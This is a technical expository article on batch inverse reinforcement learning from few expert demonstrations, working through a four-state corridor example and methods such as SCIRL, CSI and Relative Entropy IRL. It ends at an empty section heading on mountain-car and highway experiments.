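# Learning a policy from few expert trajectories in batch inverse reinforcement learning, and the effect of non-expert data

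## The task: a policy from a few demonstrations and a fixed data set

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a goal from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each step, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from recordings of an expert who already behaves well and looks for a reward that would explain that behaviour. In the batch version, often called offline, the learner has only the recordings. It cannot try an action to see what happens or ask the expert what to do in a new situation.

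The approach appeals to engineers because people often find a task easier to perform than to score. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but must also tune the reward so that the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind. Recordings of drivers making such merges, however, already exist. In a well-known early application, researchers used IRL to learn an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The batch restriction applies in fields where live experimentation is costly, such as healthcare (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020).

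Demonstrations take up an expert's time, so there may be only a handful. With so few, the learner may infer the wrong reward. Even with the right reward, it may have too little data about the environment to find a good policy.

### Decision problems, policies and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state given the current state and action, a reward R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In some papers the reward depends only on the state, while in others it also depends on the action and the next state. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action.

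Following a policy produces a stream of rewards. The value V^π(s) is the expected sum of that stream from state s onwards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, so that distant rewards count for less. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a and the policy π takes over afterwards. A Bellman equation, given here as in Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ties the two together:

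Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′) ]

The expectation is over the next state s′, so the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the state it leads to. An optimal policy has the highest possible value, and an agent that knows the optimal Q-function can act optimally by picking an action with the highest Q-value in each state. The return J(π) summarizes a policy in one number, the average of V^π over the states in which an episode may start.

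### A corridor with four states

A toy problem illustrates these definitions. States 1 to 4 lie in a row. Action L always moves the agent one state to the left and action R one state to the right, except that L in state 1 and R in state 4 leave it where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward, which is hidden from the learner, is 1 for every step from state 4 and 0 for every other step.

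The best policy is to go right in every state. Staying in state 4 forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Each step of distance from state 4 multiplies the value by 0.9, so state 3 is worth 9, state 2 is worth 8.1 and state 1 is worth 7.29.

The expert set, D_E, consists of a single demonstration with three transitions: (2, R, 3), (3, R, 4), (4, R, 4). Each transition consists of a state, the action taken and the next state. State 1 and action L do not appear in D_E.

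| State and action | Next state | In the expert set? | True reward | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, L | 1 | no | 0 | 6.561 |
| 1, R | 2 | no | 0 | 7.29 |
| 2, L | 1 | no | 0 | 6.561 |
| 2, R | 3 | yes | 0 | 8.1 |
| 3, L | 2 | no | 0 | 7.29 |
| 3, R | 4 | yes | 0 | 9 |
| 4, L | 3 | no | 1 | 9.1 |
| 4, R | 4 | yes | 1 | 10 |

Episodes normally start in state 2, where the demonstration begins, so the expert's return is 8.1. Starting in state 1 is a separate and harder case, because the learner has no record of any visit to that state. The effects of actions are easier to learn in the corridor than in most real problems, because moves are deterministic and one recorded transition is enough to show where an action leads. If outcomes were random, the learner would need many.

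### Inferring a reward, then optimising it

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner must then find a policy that does well under that reward, which Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, call the direct problem. In batch IRL, the learner uses recorded data both to infer the reward from the demonstrations and to compute a policy for it. Many IRL algorithms solve the direct problem repeatedly while they search for the reward. Others, such as the classification method of Klein and colleagues, leave it until the end.

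In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) study interactive IRL, where an agent explores its environment and queries the expert's policy as it goes. They stress that the agent must learn the dynamics (where actions lead) as well as the expert's actions to tell which rewards explain those actions. A batch learner must also learn the dynamics, but it cannot explore.

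Papers differ on what data the batch setting allows. Jarrett and colleagues define a "strictly batch" problem in which the learner has only demonstrated behaviour, with no reward signal, no knowledge of the dynamics and no further interaction. *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) also allows a fixed set of transitions that carry information about the dynamics. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) likewise assumes two data sets, one from the expert and another from a "behavioural" policy that may be more exploratory. Results from the two versions of the problem are not interchangeable, because the second data set can provide information that the demonstrations cannot.

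The main alternative, behaviour cloning, learns a policy without using a reward. It trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the recorded state. In the corridor, the classifier learns to choose R in states 2, 3 and 4, which is all it needs when starting from state 2. Its action in state 1 depends on how it generalises. A classifier that favours the most common action in its training data would choose R there too and match the expert everywhere.

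*Learning from Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2013) argues for learning a reward because a cloned policy is fixed and cannot adapt if the dynamics change. A reward describes the task, possibly independently of the dynamics, so the learner can optimise it again after a change. This optimisation is a second computation that can also go wrong.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

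Even a thorough record of an expert's behaviour does not single out one reward. The standard example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Any other constant reward has the same effect. For example, a reward of 5 for each step in the corridor gives every policy a return of 50. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) write the requirement that the expert be optimal as a set of linear inequalities on the reward, and constant rewards satisfy all of them with equality.

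Requiring the expert's actions to be strictly better than the alternatives rules out constant rewards but still allows rewards of little use. Lazzati and colleagues point out that a learner can always assign 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. This reward makes the expert optimal under any dynamics, but it only restates the demonstrations without explaining them.

More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward remains unidentifiable even given perfect information about optimal behaviour. Part of the reason is potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that attaches a number, the potential, to each state, and change the reward to

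R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step's reward now includes the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, because the potential added on reaching a state is subtracted, with the same total discount, on leaving it one step later. Only the starting state's term, −Φ(s₀), remains. Every policy's return from that state shifts by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy, as multiplying the reward by a positive number does. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any other change to the reward may lead to a suboptimal policy.

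In the corridor, shaping can make the true reward hard to recognise. Let the potential of each state be its optimal value: 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. The shaped reward for the step (2, R, 3) is then 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and it is also 0 for R in every other state. For L, it is −0.729, −1.539, −1.71 and −0.9 in states 1 to 4. The true reward, which is positive only in state 4, has become one that is zero for going right and negative for going left. Apart from the sizes of the penalties, this is the trivial reward of Lazzati and colleagues. A learner that returned it would still have the correct optimal policy for this corridor, but a person who read it would be unlikely to guess that the aim was to be in state 4.

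This kind of ambiguity is harmless for computing a policy. Skalse and colleagues observe that a learner need not identify the reward uniquely if all the candidates lead to the same result in the intended use. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) distinguish differences between rewards in scale and shaping, which never change the optimal policy, from differences that do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reach.

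State 1 of the corridor is such a state. Suppose a learner infers a reward of 1 in state 4, 0 in states 2 and 3, and x in state 1. From state 2, moving left and then staying in state 1 is worth 9x, and going right is worth 8.1, so the expert's choice to go right remains optimal as long as x is at most 0.9. In state 1, staying is worth 10x and leaving is worth x + 7.29, so staying is better if x is above 0.81. Any x between 0.81 and 0.9 is therefore consistent with all three recorded steps, but makes it optimal for an agent that starts in state 1 to stay there forever and collect no true reward.

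Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for unlimited data from an optimal policy. In states the policy does not visit, the reward is effectively unconstrained, except that it must not make leaving the visited states optimal. This exception sets the ceiling of 0.9. More runs of the same expert from state 2 would not narrow the window.

Every IRL method therefore needs a way to choose among rewards that fit. Zhu and colleagues follow Ng and Russell in preferring rewards that separate the expert's actions from the alternatives by a wide margin and are zero in most states. Maximum causal entropy IRL, the subject of Gleave and Toyer's primer, looks for the policy that matches the expert's average behaviour but is otherwise as random as possible, and derives the reward from that policy. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the method's designer, and the demonstrations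 don't confirm them in state 1.

### Non-expert transitions and their uses

Non-expert transitions are any additional steps that another policy produced. They form the non-expert set, D_N, and include several kinds that need different treatment.

Random transitions have actions drawn at random. In their 2013 experiments, Piot and colleagues start each random trajectory in a uniformly chosen state and give every action the same probability at each step. One set-up combines 50 of these trajectories, each ten steps long, with a single expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. Unlabelled data are transitions of unknown quality with no recorded reward, such as the ordinary logs of a hospital or vehicle fleet, and some of the behaviour in them may be excellent. The additional set in Piot and colleagues' 2014 paper is close to this, since they make no assumption about how its actions were chosen and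 include the expert's own transitions in it. Known-suboptimal data, such as a trainee's early attempts, come from a policy that there are independent grounds to rank below the expert's.

The label "known-suboptimal" usually fits a random policy as a whole, but it does not fit every transition. Half of all random actions in the corridor are R, which is also the expert's choice, so a method that treated each random transition as an example of what to avoid would penalise going right.

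A learner can use D_N in three ways. The first is to find out what actions the expert didn't try would do. To judge whether the expert was right to choose R in state 2, it helps to know what L would have done, and D_E has no record of it. Klein and colleagues discuss this problem for feature expectations, the expected discounted sums of reward features that follow a state and an action. From expert transitions alone, they expect an accurate estimate for the action the expert took but see "little hope" for any other. Lazzati and colleagues prove a related result. If the learner knows nothing about where non-expert actions lead, the only rewards certain to make the expert optimal are those that give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. This excludes rewards under which the expert gives up immediate reward for later gain, and IRL becomes more like cloning.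 The quality of the non-expert behaviour doesn't matter for this purpose. The transition (2, L, 1) is a mistake, but it is informative because it shows where L leads from state 2, where the expert would never choose it.

The learner can also contrast the non-expert data with the expert's trajectories. A long random walk in the corridor spends a quarter of its time in each state, while the expert settles in state 4, which suggests that state 4 is rewarding. Relative Entropy IRL, one of the algorithms that Piot and colleagues test in their 2013 paper, builds on this kind of comparison. It looks for a distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature expectation while staying as close as possible to the distribution under a random policy. If D_N came largely from other experts, the difference would shrink towards zero, and whatever the learner inferred from it would be mostly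 noise.

The additional set's remaining use is in the second stage, where the learner has a reward and must compute a policy without touching the environment. For that it needs transitions from the places the policy might go. The extent to which a data set contains the states and actions that a policy would visit is usually called coverage. Piot and colleagues say in their 2014 paper that IRL algorithms need the additional set for this reason. For the second stage they use least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which computes a policy from recorded transitions, and they report that it does not often give good results for IRL with only the expert's transitions. In the corridor, (1, R, 2) is the transition that would show a way out of state 1.

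One batch of random transitions may serve all three purposes at once, so it is easy to credit the wrong one when performance improves. In their 2013 experiments, Piot and colleagues avoided part of this confusion by computing the final policies with exact policy iteration and full knowledge of the dynamics. The random transitions could therefore affect the outcome only through the reward that Relative Entropy IRL inferred from them. This isolates the first stage, inferring a reward, but the experiments do not measure how well the second stage, computing a policy from that reward, works with little data.

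### Splitting the loss in true return

To tell where a learned policy went wrong, one first needs to measure how wrong it is. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing its value with that of the expert's policy, both computed under the true reward. Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one does not work, because two rewards may differ in every state and still share an optimal policy. Counting the states in which the learned policy departs from the expert's is better but still misleading, because, as Arora and Doshi observe, an error in just one state can ruin the task. An experimenter can compare values in a test problem whose true reward is known, but not in an application where the reward is what one is trying to find.

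The total gap in true return divides exactly into two parts:

J(expert) − J(learned policy) = [J(expert) − J(optimal policy for the learned reward)] + [J(optimal policy for the learned reward) − J(learned policy)]

The first bracket is the reward error, the true return lost by optimising the learned reward perfectly instead of following the expert. The second is the policy-optimisation error, the further loss from optimising with limited data. All the returns use the true reward. Piot and colleagues (2013) give the reward error, averaged over a distribution of states, as one of two quantities that an IRL method might try to minimise. The other is the expert's shortfall under the *learned* reward. We can define it without knowing the true reward, but a reward of zero everywhere makes it zero.

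Either error can occur without the other. If the learner uses the reward with x = 0.85 in state 1, knows the dynamics and optimises perfectly, it goes right from state 2, like the expert, and loses nothing. From state 1 it stays there and earns 0, whereas the expert would earn 7.29, and this loss is due entirely to reward error.

Now suppose instead that the learner has found the true reward but has only the three expert transitions with which to compute a policy. It can calculate Q-values for R in states 2, 3 and 4, but it has no data for any other pair and must use a default value. With a default of 0, R has the higher value in all three states, and the policy is perfect from state 2. With a default of 20, the Q-values for R in states 2, 3 and 4 are 18, 18 and 19, so L has the higher value in each. The agent moves left from state 2, never reaches state 4, and loses the full 8.1. The reward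 and the demonstrations were the same in both cases, so the loss is due entirely to the default value the algorithm used for actions it had never seen.

When several policies are optimal for the learned reward, the reward error depends on which one is chosen. Under the zero reward, the error from state 2 can be anything from 0 to 8.1, so an experimenter who reports it must fix a rule for breaking ties. The policy-optimisation error can also be negative. If a learner with x = 0.85 optimised badly and went right from state 1 by accident, its reward error would be 7.29, its policy-optimisation error −7.29, and its total loss zero. A good final score is therefore weak evidence that the learner inferred a good reward.

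## Recovering a reward from few trajectories by classification

An IRL algorithm that solves the direct problem again for every reward it tries works poorly when data are scarce, because each solution is unreliable. Between 2011 and 2013, Edouard Klein, Matthieu Geist and their co-workers used ordinary classification to infer the reward without these repeated solutions.

Many classifiers score every possible label and choose the one with the highest score. If the inputs are states and the labels are actions, such a classifier behaves just like an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes two algorithms that exploit this similarity. SCIRL (structured classification for IRL) puts information about the dynamics into the classifier before training it, while CSI (cascaded supervised IRL) trains a plain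 classifier and brings in the dynamics afterwards.

### SCIRL: feature expectations as inputs to a classifier

SCIRL, which Klein and colleagues published in 2012, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = θ·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that describe the state, and θ is the list of weights that the algorithm has to find. The expert's Q-function then has the same weights:

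Q(s, a) = θ·μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The expert's feature expectation μ is taken over trajectories that start in state s with action a and then follow the expert's policy. With an estimate of μ, the learner can compute the expert's Q-values for any candidate reward without solving a decision problem.

The algorithm therefore trains a linear classifier to predict the expert's actions, using μ(s, a) to describe each state and action. The classifier learns weights that give the expert's actions the highest scores, and SCIRL returns the reward with those same weights. An ordinary classifier uses only the present state, but μ also includes information about what tends to follow.

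For training, Klein and colleagues use a large-margin loss over the N recorded steps:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ { maxₐ [ θ·μ(sᵢ, a) + L(sᵢ, a) ] − θ·μ(sᵢ, aᵢ) } + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The margin L is 0 for the expert's own action aᵢ and 1 for any other. A recorded step therefore adds nothing to the loss if the expert's action outscores every alternative by at least 1, and otherwise adds the shortfall. The last term, a regulariser scaled by λ, keeps the weights small.

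### Estimating where the actions lead

All of this depends on the estimate of μ. Each component of μ is the expert's Q-function for a reward equal to one feature, so any method for evaluating a fixed policy can supply it. Klein, Geist and Pietquin introduced one such method, LSTD-μ, in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* (2011). The name stands for least-squares temporal differences, applied to feature expectations. The method approximates μ(s, a) by a linear combination of basis functions ψ(s, a) and looks for coefficients that satisfy the Bellman equation as well as possible on the recorded transitions:

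μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γμ(s′, a′), where a′ is the expert's action in s′

The matrix Ψ stacks the basis functions of all recorded pairs, Ψ′ stacks those of the pairs that follow, and Φ stacks the reward features. The coefficients are [Ψᵀ(Ψ − γΨ′)]⁻¹ΨᵀΦ, so one matrix inversion serves every feature. Klein's doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse* (2013), applies a standard error bound for this kind of estimate. One part of the error depends on how well the basis functions can represent μ, and another shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of transitions.

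In the corridor, we can give each of the eight state-action pairs its own basis function and each state its own reward feature (a "one-hot" description). LSTD-μ is then exact when given all eight transitions. For L in state 3 it returns (0, 0.9, 1.81, 7.29), the discounted visits to states 1 to 4 of an agent that steps left once and then follows the expert. Given only D_E, the matrix rows for the five missing pairs contain only zeros, so the matrix has no inverse. Adding a small constant to the diagonal, as Klein's version of the algorithm does, makes the inversion possible, but it also sets μ to zero for every missing pair, so those values contain no information about L.

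To use the transition (2, L, 1), LSTD-μ also needs the expert's action in state 1, which D_E does not contain. Klein notes that the method can use non-expert data if the learner can ask the expert about arbitrary states. A batch learner can't do this, so it must guess the action, for example by using a cloned policy's prediction.

LSTD-μ does not seem to be the main limitation when the right data are available. Klein tested it on an inverted pendulum, as part of an iterative IRL algorithm that also computed policies with LSPI. One version took its feature expectations from LSTD-μ and the other from a simulator. Both had 100 expert transitions and a set of up to 3,000 random ones. As the random set grew, the two versions improved in the same way over 100 repetitions. Klein concluded that the repeated policy computations needed more data than the feature expectations did.

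### The expert-only heuristic

For a learner that has nothing except D_E, Klein and colleagues propose a shortcut. For the action that the expert took, the learner adds up the discounted features over the remainder of the recorded trajectory. For any other action it assumes

μ(s, other action) = γμ(s, expert's action)

In words, a wrong action only wastes one time step, because the expert would correct it at once. Klein's thesis compares this to a passenger who briefly nudges the steering wheel of a dual-control car.

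We can now run SCIRL on the corridor by hand, with one-hot features and λ = 1. The trajectory visits states 2, 3 and 4, so the estimates for R are

- μ(2, R) = (0, 1, 0.9, 0.81)
- μ(3, R) = (0, 0, 1, 0.9)
- μ(4, R) = (0, 0, 0, 1)

and those for L are 0.9 times as large. The expert's action therefore leads L by only 0.1 θ·μ(s, R), which stays below the required margin of 1 in all three states. The loss is then at its minimum where θ equals 0.1/3 times the sum of the three vectors. This gives state rewards of (0, 0.033, 0.063, 0.090).

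The reward rises towards state 4, and its optimal policy goes right everywhere, including from state 1. SCIRL had no data on state 1, so the regularisation term left the weight of that state's feature at zero. The reward there is therefore zero, which is lower than in the other states. As long as every step falls short of the margin, the heuristic makes SCIRL reward each state in proportion to the expert's discounted visits to it, which is why state 3 has a reward even though the expert only passed through it.

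Accurate feature expectations give a different reward. Suppose the learner has all eight transitions and correctly guesses that the expert would go right from state 1. LSTD-μ then supplies the exact μ, and minimising the same loss over the same three expert steps gives rewards of about (−0.14, −0.12, −0.27, 0.53). As in the true reward, only state 4 is now positive. Both rewards lead to the right optimal policy in this corridor, but a person could work out from the second what the expert wanted.

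The heuristic is slightly wrong even here. Under the true reward, it gives L in state 3 a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, but the correct value is 7.29, because a step left delays the agent by two time steps (one away and one back). The error becomes serious when the agent can't recover from a mistake. If L in state 3 dropped the agent into a pit with no exit, the correct value would be 0 and the heuristic would still give 8.1. Klein warns that the approximation probably fails in systems where a small deviation leads to a region the agent can hardly leave. Whether this error spoils the learned reward depends on the features. With one-hot features, the unseen pit would get a reward of zero and the agent would avoid it anyway. If the only feature were distance from the goal, a pit beside the goal could get a high reward, and D_E would contain no data to correct it.

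### What the error bound guarantees

Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is nearly optimal for the reward that SCIRL returns, provided that its two inputs are accurate. Write V\* for the best possible value under the learned reward R_θ, and V^E for the expert's value under it. Then

0 ≤ E[ V\* − V^E ] ≤ C_f/(1 − γ) × ( ε_Q + ε_c × 2γ‖R_θ‖/(1 − γ) )

The average is over ρ_E, the distribution of states that the expert visits in the long run. The terms are as follows.

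- ε_c is the classification error, the share of those states in which the trained classifier picks an action other than the expert's.
- ε_Q measures the damage from errors in μ. In each state it takes the largest error in the estimated Q-values minus the smallest, because an error common to all actions would not change their order.
- ‖R_θ‖ is the largest reward in absolute value, and makes the bound independent of the reward's scale.
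- C_f is a concentration coefficient. It compares how often any sequence of policies could reach a state with how often the expert is there, and takes the worst case.

If both errors are zero, the expert's policy is the only optimal policy for the learned reward. This rules out the zero reward, which would satisfy the inequality trivially. Klein and colleagues point out that zero weights amount to choosing actions at random, which gives the worst possible classification error, so training is very unlikely to produce them.

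The bound guarantees little when there are few demonstrations. For γ = 0.9, it multiplies the classification error by 180 C_f‖R_θ‖. No gap in value can exceed 20‖R_θ‖, and C_f is at least 1, so even with a perfect μ the bound is vacuous once the classifier errs in more than one state in nine. In the corridor, the expert ends up in state 4 permanently, and a policy that moves left reaches states where ρ_E is zero. C_f is therefore infinite, which makes the bound vacuous there too. The heuristic adds further error through ε_Q, and expert data alone can't limit that error. Klein and colleagues therefore treat the expert-only version as outside their analysis and support it with experiments.

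### Deep successor features

LSTD-μ also depends on well-chosen basis functions. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, replace the linear approximation with a neural network that estimates feature expectations, also called successor features. They train the network like a deep Q-network. For each recorded transition, its output for (s, a) should match φ(s, a) plus γ times its average output in the next state under the policy being evaluated.

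In each iteration, the network estimates the feature expectation of a candidate policy, a margin-based step adjusts the reward weights to separate the expert from the candidates so far, and a deep Q-network computes the next candidate. Since all the data come from the expert, the network can evaluate a candidate properly only if the candidate behaves much like the expert. Lee and colleagues therefore replace the random initial policy that most IRL algorithms use. They first train a separate network to predict both the expert's action and the next state, then use its predictions as the initial policy and its hidden layers as the features.

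Lee and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks (mountain car, cart-pole and acrobot) with 1 to 1,000 expert episodes, and averaged the results over five trials. The deep method beat both SCIRL and a combination of LSTD-μ with LSPI at every data size, and came close to the expert with about a tenth of the data. The two older methods did worse than the imitation policy they started from. Lee and colleagues attributed this to poor data coverage, which leaves the least-squares equations with too few constraints, and to the difficulty of tuning SCIRL's heuristic. The scores don't show whether the fault lay there or in the second stage, where every method had to compute its policy from expert data alone. The deep method matched or exceeded the imitation policy, but much of its success may come from that policy, which kept the search close to the data.

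### CSI: classify, then regress

*A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) presents CSI, a three-step method that does not use feature expectations.

1. Train a classifier on the expert's states and actions, and keep its score function q(s, a).
2. For each transition (s, a, s′) in the non-expert set, compute r = q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′).
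3. Fit a regression that predicts r from s and a. The fitted function is the reward.

The second step inverts the Bellman equation. If q were the optimal Q-function of some reward, r would equal that reward plus noise from the random next state, which the regression averages out. The method can use any classifier that produces scores and any regression method, whereas SCIRL requires a classifier that is linear in the estimated feature expectations.

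Suppose a tabular classifier, which learns each state separately, gives R a score of 1 and L a score of 0 in states 2, 3 and 4. It has no data for state 1, so both actions score 0 there. The table shows the rewards CSI computes from all eight transitions and from D_E alone, the latter with a heuristic described below.

| Transition | Score of the action | Best score in the next state | Reward, all eight transitions | Reward, expert-only heuristic |
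|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, L, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| (1, R, 2) | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | none |
| (2, L, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| (2, R, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (3, L, 2) | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| (3, R, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (4, L, 3) | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| (4, R, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With all eight transitions and a tabular regression, the optimal policy goes right from states 2, 3 and 4, but the two actions tie in state 1. Going right from state 1 earns −0.9 and leads to a value of 1, discounted to 0.9, for a total of 0, and staying there forever also earns 0. By construction, the optimal Q-function for this reward is q itself, so optimising the reward perfectly recovers the classifier's policy, including its lack of preference in state 1. The five extra transitions therefore don't change the policy, even though one of them shows the way out of state 1.

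Any generalisation beyond the classifier must therefore come from a regression that cannot reproduce every value in the table. If the regression can use only the action, it averages the values for each action, giving rewards of −0.15 for R and −0.45 for L, and the optimal policy goes right from state 1 too. But if it can use only the state, as SCIRL's reward does, the averages for states 1 to 4 are −0.45, 0.05, −0.4 and −0.4. The optimal policy under this reward moves back and forth between states 2 and 3, so an agent starting in state 2 loses the full true return of 8.1.

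So restricting the reward can supply the missing knowledge about state 1, or it can ruin the policy in states where the expert gave clear evidence. A state-only reward worked for SCIRL because SCIRL applied the restriction while choosing the weights, and so searched for the state-only reward that best explained the expert's actions. CSI fixes its scores before the regression, which can't change them to suit a state-only reward.

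Klein's thesis gives the corresponding bound, again for the expert's shortfall under the learned reward:

0 ≤ E[ V\* − V^E ] ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × ( ε_c Δq + ε_R (1 + C) )

Here Δq is the largest difference between the best and worst scores in any state, and ε_R is the regression error, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The coefficient C compares the expert's state distribution only with that of the optimal policy for the learned reward, so it is milder than C_f and is close to 1 when the two policies are similar. Klein argues that the errors are also easier to control, because both come from standard supervised learning. Regression error can still weaken the bound. For the shuttling policy above, a state-only regression leaves errors of 0.5 in states 3 and 4, half the range of the scores.

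When only expert data is available, CSI uses a different heuristic from SCIRL. The learner computes r for the expert's transitions and subtracts 1 from the lowest value. It then adds artificial examples that assign the resulting reward to every action the expert did not take in the recorded states. Without these examples, a regression trained only on the expert's actions might well predict higher rewards for other actions.

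In the corridor, the recovered reward is 0.1 for R and −0.9 for L in states 2 to 4. This is the trivial reward of Lazzati and colleagues, which gives 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to the rest, plus a constant 0.1. The reward in state 1 again depends on how the regression extrapolates. If it predicts 0 for both actions there, the agent leaves, and if it predicts anything above 0.1, the agent stays.

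### Contrast with random trajectories: Relative Entropy IRL

Both heuristics invent a penalty for the actions that the expert did not take. Relative Entropy IRL instead compares the expert's trajectories with non-expert ones. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the match with the expert's average features to be approximate, within a tolerance that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. If Q(τ) is the probability of a trajectory τ under a baseline policy, such as a random one, the distribution they arrive at has the form

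P(τ) ∝ Q(τ) exp( θ·f(τ) )

where f(τ) is the discounted sum of features along the trajectory, and the weights θ define the reward.

To find θ, the algorithm repeatedly compares the expert's average features with those under P, and raises the weight of any feature the expert collects more of. It estimates the average under P from the recorded non-expert trajectories. Each trajectory counts in proportion to exp(θ·f(τ)) times the probability of its actions under the baseline policy, divided by their probability under the policy that produced them. The transition probabilities cancel, so the algorithm needs no model of the environment.

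In the corridor, a random agent that starts in state 2 and takes two steps is equally likely to visit 2-3-4, 2-3-2, 2-1-2 or 2-1-1. If θ starts at zero and we ignore the tolerance, the first comparison with the expert's 2-3-4 moves the weights in the direction (−0.65, −0.41, 0.45, 0.61). State 1 gets a negative reward because random agents go there and the expert does not. Unlike SCIRL's default of zero for state 1, this reward is based on some evidence, but that evidence is only as reliable as the assumption that the expert could have gone to state 1 and chose not to.

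The correction for the sampling policy matters in practice because it requires that policy's action probabilities. These are known by design for random transitions, but the learner would have to estimate them for hospital or vehicle fleet logs, and the errors multiply over a long trajectory.

Boularias and colleagues tested Relative Entropy IRL with ten demonstrations and a varying number of uniformly random trajectories, over 1,000 trials. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, it learned a reward close to the expert's, as did a maximum entropy method that first estimated the transition probabilities. On a 50 × 50 grid, ten random trajectories were enough for Relative Entropy IRL to find a reward similar to the expert's. The maximum entropy method failed to learn the goal's high reward on the grid because trajectories that started all over it led to an inaccurate model. In both tests,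 Boularias and colleagues computed the final policies with the true dynamics, as Piot and colleagues later did, so the results bear only on learning the reward.

### A softmax version with repeated regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) also uses classification followed by regression, but assumes that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Under this maximum entropy model, better actions are more likely but poor ones still occur. The action frequencies therefore indicate how much better one action is than another, which a flawless expert's choices would not.

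Their central observation is that log π(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, is already a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. Every other reward that fits equally well differs from it only by potential-based shaping. To single out one of them, the user chooses a reference policy β and requires the average reward under β to be zero in every state. One might, for example, fix the reward of some default action at zero. The right potential is then the solution of a linear equation. The algorithm classifies to estimate u = log π, sets v to zero, and repeatedly regresses

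Σₐ β(a | s′) [ γv(s′, a) − u(s′, a) ]

on s and a, with the fitted function as the new v. The number of regressions needed grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. A final formula combines u and v into the reward.

Using log-probabilities as scores repairs a weakness of CSI, whose scores have no fixed meaning. Many score functions can classify perfectly, and CSI derives a different reward from each, but log-probabilities have a definite scale under the softmax model. Some of the difficulty remains, as the corridor shows. Suppose the classifier gives R a probability of 0.9 in states 2 to 4, and 0.5 in state 1, where it has no data. An agent that follows the softmax model will reproduce these probabilities and choose R only half the time in state 1. An agent that maximises the same reward will always go right. With log π as the reward, each step in state 1 has a reward of −0.69 and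 each step right in the other states has a reward of −0.11, so staying is worth −6.9 and leaving is worth −1.6. The reward happens to attract the agent to states where the classifier is confident, which are usually the states that the expert visited. This is useful, but it depends more on the classifier than on the expert's goals.

van der Laan and colleagues bound the error in v by the sum of three parts: the classification error in u divided by 1 − γ, a remainder that vanishes as the regressions are repeated, and the discounted errors of the regressions themselves. Small expert sets put most strain on the first part, because the error is in log-probabilities. An estimate of 0.001 where the true probability is 0.01 is off by 2.3, and a few trajectories can hardly distinguish the two. The analysis also requires the data to cover the actions that the reference policy takes. A softmax expert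 tries everything sooner or later, so its own data can meet this condition if there are enough of them. The expert of the corridor never tries L, and log 0 is not even defined.

The experiments do not test small samples. They use a 4 × 4 grid and two versions of an 8 × 8 grid, with 100 runs each, and every method receives the true transition probabilities. In the results table, the new method's error in Q-value differences on the larger grid with a linear reward is 0.017, against 0.27 for maximum entropy IRL. With a nonlinear reward, which the linear maximum entropy method cannot represent, the errors are 0.23 and 0.83. The paper's text gives different figures, including a better correlation for maximum entropy IRL with the nonlinear reward (0.83 against 0.73), so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

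### The mountain-car and highway experiments

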